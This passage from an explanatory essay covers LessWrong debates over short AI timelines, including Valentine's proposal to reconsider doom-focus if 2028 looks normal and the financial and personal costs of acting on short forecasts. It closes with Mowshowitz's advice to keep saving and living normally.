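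Valentine's explanation starts with his parents, who had lived through warnings about unbreathable air, population collapse and Y2K, the computer fault that people feared would cause chaos in 2000. His father thought that people who couldn't face their own death projected the fear onto the world. Valentine suspects that the fear starts in infancy. A baby whom nobody comforted may grow into an adult who finds the whole world terrifying and describes its horrors as a way of crying for help. Other frightened people agree that things are terrible, which he thinks feels a little like being heard but comforts nobody, so they all describe the danger in stronger terms.

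Valentine accepts that AI is a real concern and doesn't insist on the details of this theory. It may partly describe him, since he writes in his LessWrong profile that he realised in 2020 he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

He argues that alarm makes sense in a burning house, but in one that is sinking into quicksand over decades, it leaves people just as trapped and also exhausted. He therefore proposed that if life in January 2028 felt basically as it did in June 2025, people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He called this a collective stop-loss order, after the orders investors use to sell a share automatically if it falls to a certain price, so that they don't have to make the decision while they are losing money.

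Many of the replies were about the date. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 most likely, so a normal 2028 would contradict almost none of them. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he had honestly believed the dates in *AI 2027* and now gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) have since added a note to the *AI 2027* website explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

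Another commenter thought that working frantically now and relaxing in 2028 was the wrong way round. They argued that most people should take it easier today, while a few keep working at full speed in case the end is near, and that everyone should speed up as it gets closer. They exempted anyone who really expected the end within two years. Others pointed out that an uneventful 2028 would be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but hardly any about how dangerous it will be. A reply to Annapurna's question about retirement saving makes a related point about Y2K, which the commenter remembers as a real danger that passed without catastrophe because software engineers worked hard to prevent one.

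One reply suggested a test that doesn't require waiting, which is to check whether people discuss AI timelines far more than their usefulness justifies. If they do, emotion is probably driving them, because forecasting timelines is emotionally gripping but only moderately useful for deciding what to do, whereas research into how AI systems work internally is useful but less gripping. The commenter guessed that Valentine was right about most people in AI safety and wrong about a distinct minority. But people also need timelines to plan their own lives, so a strong interest in them is weak evidence of old trauma.

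Valentine conceded that he had made some wrong assumptions and that choosing a date for everyone was much trickier than he had expected.

With 13 months to go, his condition already looks hard for anyone who works in AI to meet. November's estimate puts the speed-up from AI ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in July Lifland and Kokotajlo had found measured progress running behind it. A Shepard tone seems to rise without getting higher, whereas AI systems have become much more capable. The alarm also eased when forecasts moved later during 2025, and Kokotajlo said it had been "really nice, psychologically" to have more time. Forecasts moved earlier again in 2026.

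But December 2026 may feel a lot like June 2025 to a schoolteacher whose job and pension haven't changed. Valentine never defined "basically like it does today" and asked readers to suggest details. Anyone who wants to use his check would do better to decide now on something observable, such as whether AI companies still employ human researchers.

The date has become more useful since Habryka criticised it, because the boldest forecasts now fall before it. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a forecast with a 50% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 and to a slower one with a 10% chance. If 2028 begins without such AI, the weight on the faster forecast should fall from 50% to 36%. That drop justifies reviewing a plan but doesn't show that the fear was unfounded. Dean Valentine (2026), who isn't the writer who proposed the check, gives about a 20% chance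 of such AI by the end of 2027 in *Cold Takes* and thinks it will probably arrive within three years. He says in advance that a miss in 2027 wouldn't discredit the people who had worried.

### Do these bets weaken people?

Several choices based on short timelines can go wrong together. In the earlier examples, dropping out of university with two years left cost about $990,000 in lifetime pay, and skipping ten years of pension saving cost about $535,000 by retirement. Someone who did both would suffer both losses if the future turned out to be ordinary, and would have less pay to rebuild their savings with. If they had also let old friendships lapse, they might have nobody to stay with while they looked for work.

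These choices can also reduce how much a person contributes to the cause. Mowshowitz advises people to stay "sane and healthy and financially intact" because someone may later offer them a chance to make a difference. A 30-year-old without savings may be unable to take an unpaid fellowship or leave an employer whose conduct they object to, because they need to pay the rent. Mowshowitz adds that people who aren't ready for a normal future worry about it, as do those who love them, and that colleagues and employers notice.

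He also warns that a mistake becomes hard to admit if the consequences seem too dire. People who have lost a career because of a forecast have a strong motive to keep believing it, as the Camping followers with the most at stake did, and may be the last to notice that the evidence has changed. That is a serious handicap in a field that depends on forecasts.

The despair can do damage even without any such bet. In a reply to *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one person wrote that they had needed about a decade to get over learning about existential risk and feeling that they had failed morally, and that they were now happier and more productive. Another described apocalyptic belief as an excuse to avoid small, unpleasant problems, such as an overdue bill or dirty dishes.

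Some choices leave a person better off even if the forecast is wrong. Alice Blair left MIT for a job, and she would still have the experience, published work and contacts. Someone who leaves university just to wait for the end would not gain these. The case for lasting damage is strongest for people who give up savings, qualifications or friends without getting anything durable in return. Nobody has followed these people for long enough to know how often that happens.

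### Copying and shared error

A young person may copy a decision made by someone they admire without having that person's safety net. Soares stopped saving for retirement after working for a while as a Google engineer, and he leads an established organisation. Jeff Kaufman has also stopped, but he and his wife could pay off their house and still have about $1 million. A 22-year-old who follows their example is taking a much larger risk than either man.

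People also copy the forecasts. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that timelines are very short, and has five friends who believe they are, each of whom would be twice as likely to believe this if it were true than if it were false. If the friends reached their views independently, the person should now be about 78% confident. If all five got the belief from the same scenario or podcast, they count as only one piece of evidence, and the person should be about 18% confident. Someone living in a group house in Berkeley would find it hard to tell which of these situations they were in.

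Even experts' forecasts are less independent than they seem. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest single reason for their November change, and Mowshowitz describes many others revising their dates in response to it. If METR's estimate was badly wrong, many of these forecasts would be wrong too. Mowshowitz worried that month that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility.

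Short timelines also get more publicity than long ones. Commenters on Valentine's post noted that *AI 2027* had its own animated website and a YouTube video, and Habryka agreed that coverage was biased towards very short timelines. Valentine had belonged to this community since 2011, yet he told Habryka he hadn't known that most of its forecasts were for the 2030s. A newcomer is even more likely to mistake the most alarming forecast for a typical one.

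Beliefs of this kind seem to have harmed people before. Mowshowitz describes Cate Hall, who acted on an earlier one and later said publicly that she had been very wrong. He saw some of that episode himself and says another observer reported dozens of similar cases. He thinks the beliefs came largely from a "local social information cascade", in which people take each other's confidence as evidence until hardly anyone checks the facts. He asks readers to consider whether this is happening again. His account relies on recollections, so the number of people harmed is uncertain.

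Demands for consistency can make lasting damage more likely. Someone who is teased for still having a pension may empty it to prove they are serious about short timelines. Mowshowitz warns readers not to give up their fallback options merely to answer critics who wonder why they still have them.

### What people in the community advise

The published advice is much more conventional than the best-known examples suggest. Mowshowitz thought extinction from AI was very likely if AGI came reasonably soon, but his guiding principle in 2023 was that normal life is worth living anyway. He told readers to keep saving most of what they otherwise would, though he preferred to call this building up assets, which are useful at any age. He approved of taking out a mortgage, starting a business (preferably not one that speeds up AI) and learning to code. He told people worried about their jobs not to quit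 yet.

He was emphatically in favor of having children. He thought they give parents hope and something to protect, and that creative work fills only part of a day anyway. He could think of very few people whose AI work was important enough to change this advice, and told readers they weren't among them. He wouldn't hide the danger from his own children, but saw no use in telling a child they might not grow up.

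Newer advice on saving has been similar. *How much money should we be saving for retirement* recommends saving less but not stopping, and the first two replies to Annapurna opposed stopping. But Kaufman has since stopped, and nobody has polled the community, so these examples can't show what most members think. People who write advice may also be more cautious in public than in their own lives.

Some readers of the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's advice disagreed with it. One was very averse to having children because of the risk of futures with extreme suffering. Another thought the delays Mowshowitz had considered plausible, such as running out of training data, had become less likely, and asked whether he would change anything after *AI 2027*.

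Part of Mowshowitz's argument has weakened. In 2023, he wrote that even the most extreme timelines he had seen, with a high chance of doom within a decade, were long enough for people to suffer the consequences of debt and neglected health. Some forecasts are now much shorter, and a person who really had only a year left could ignore most long-term effects. Mowshowitz expects more time than that. In November 2026, he thought it realistic but unlikely that humanity would pass the point of no return during 2027.
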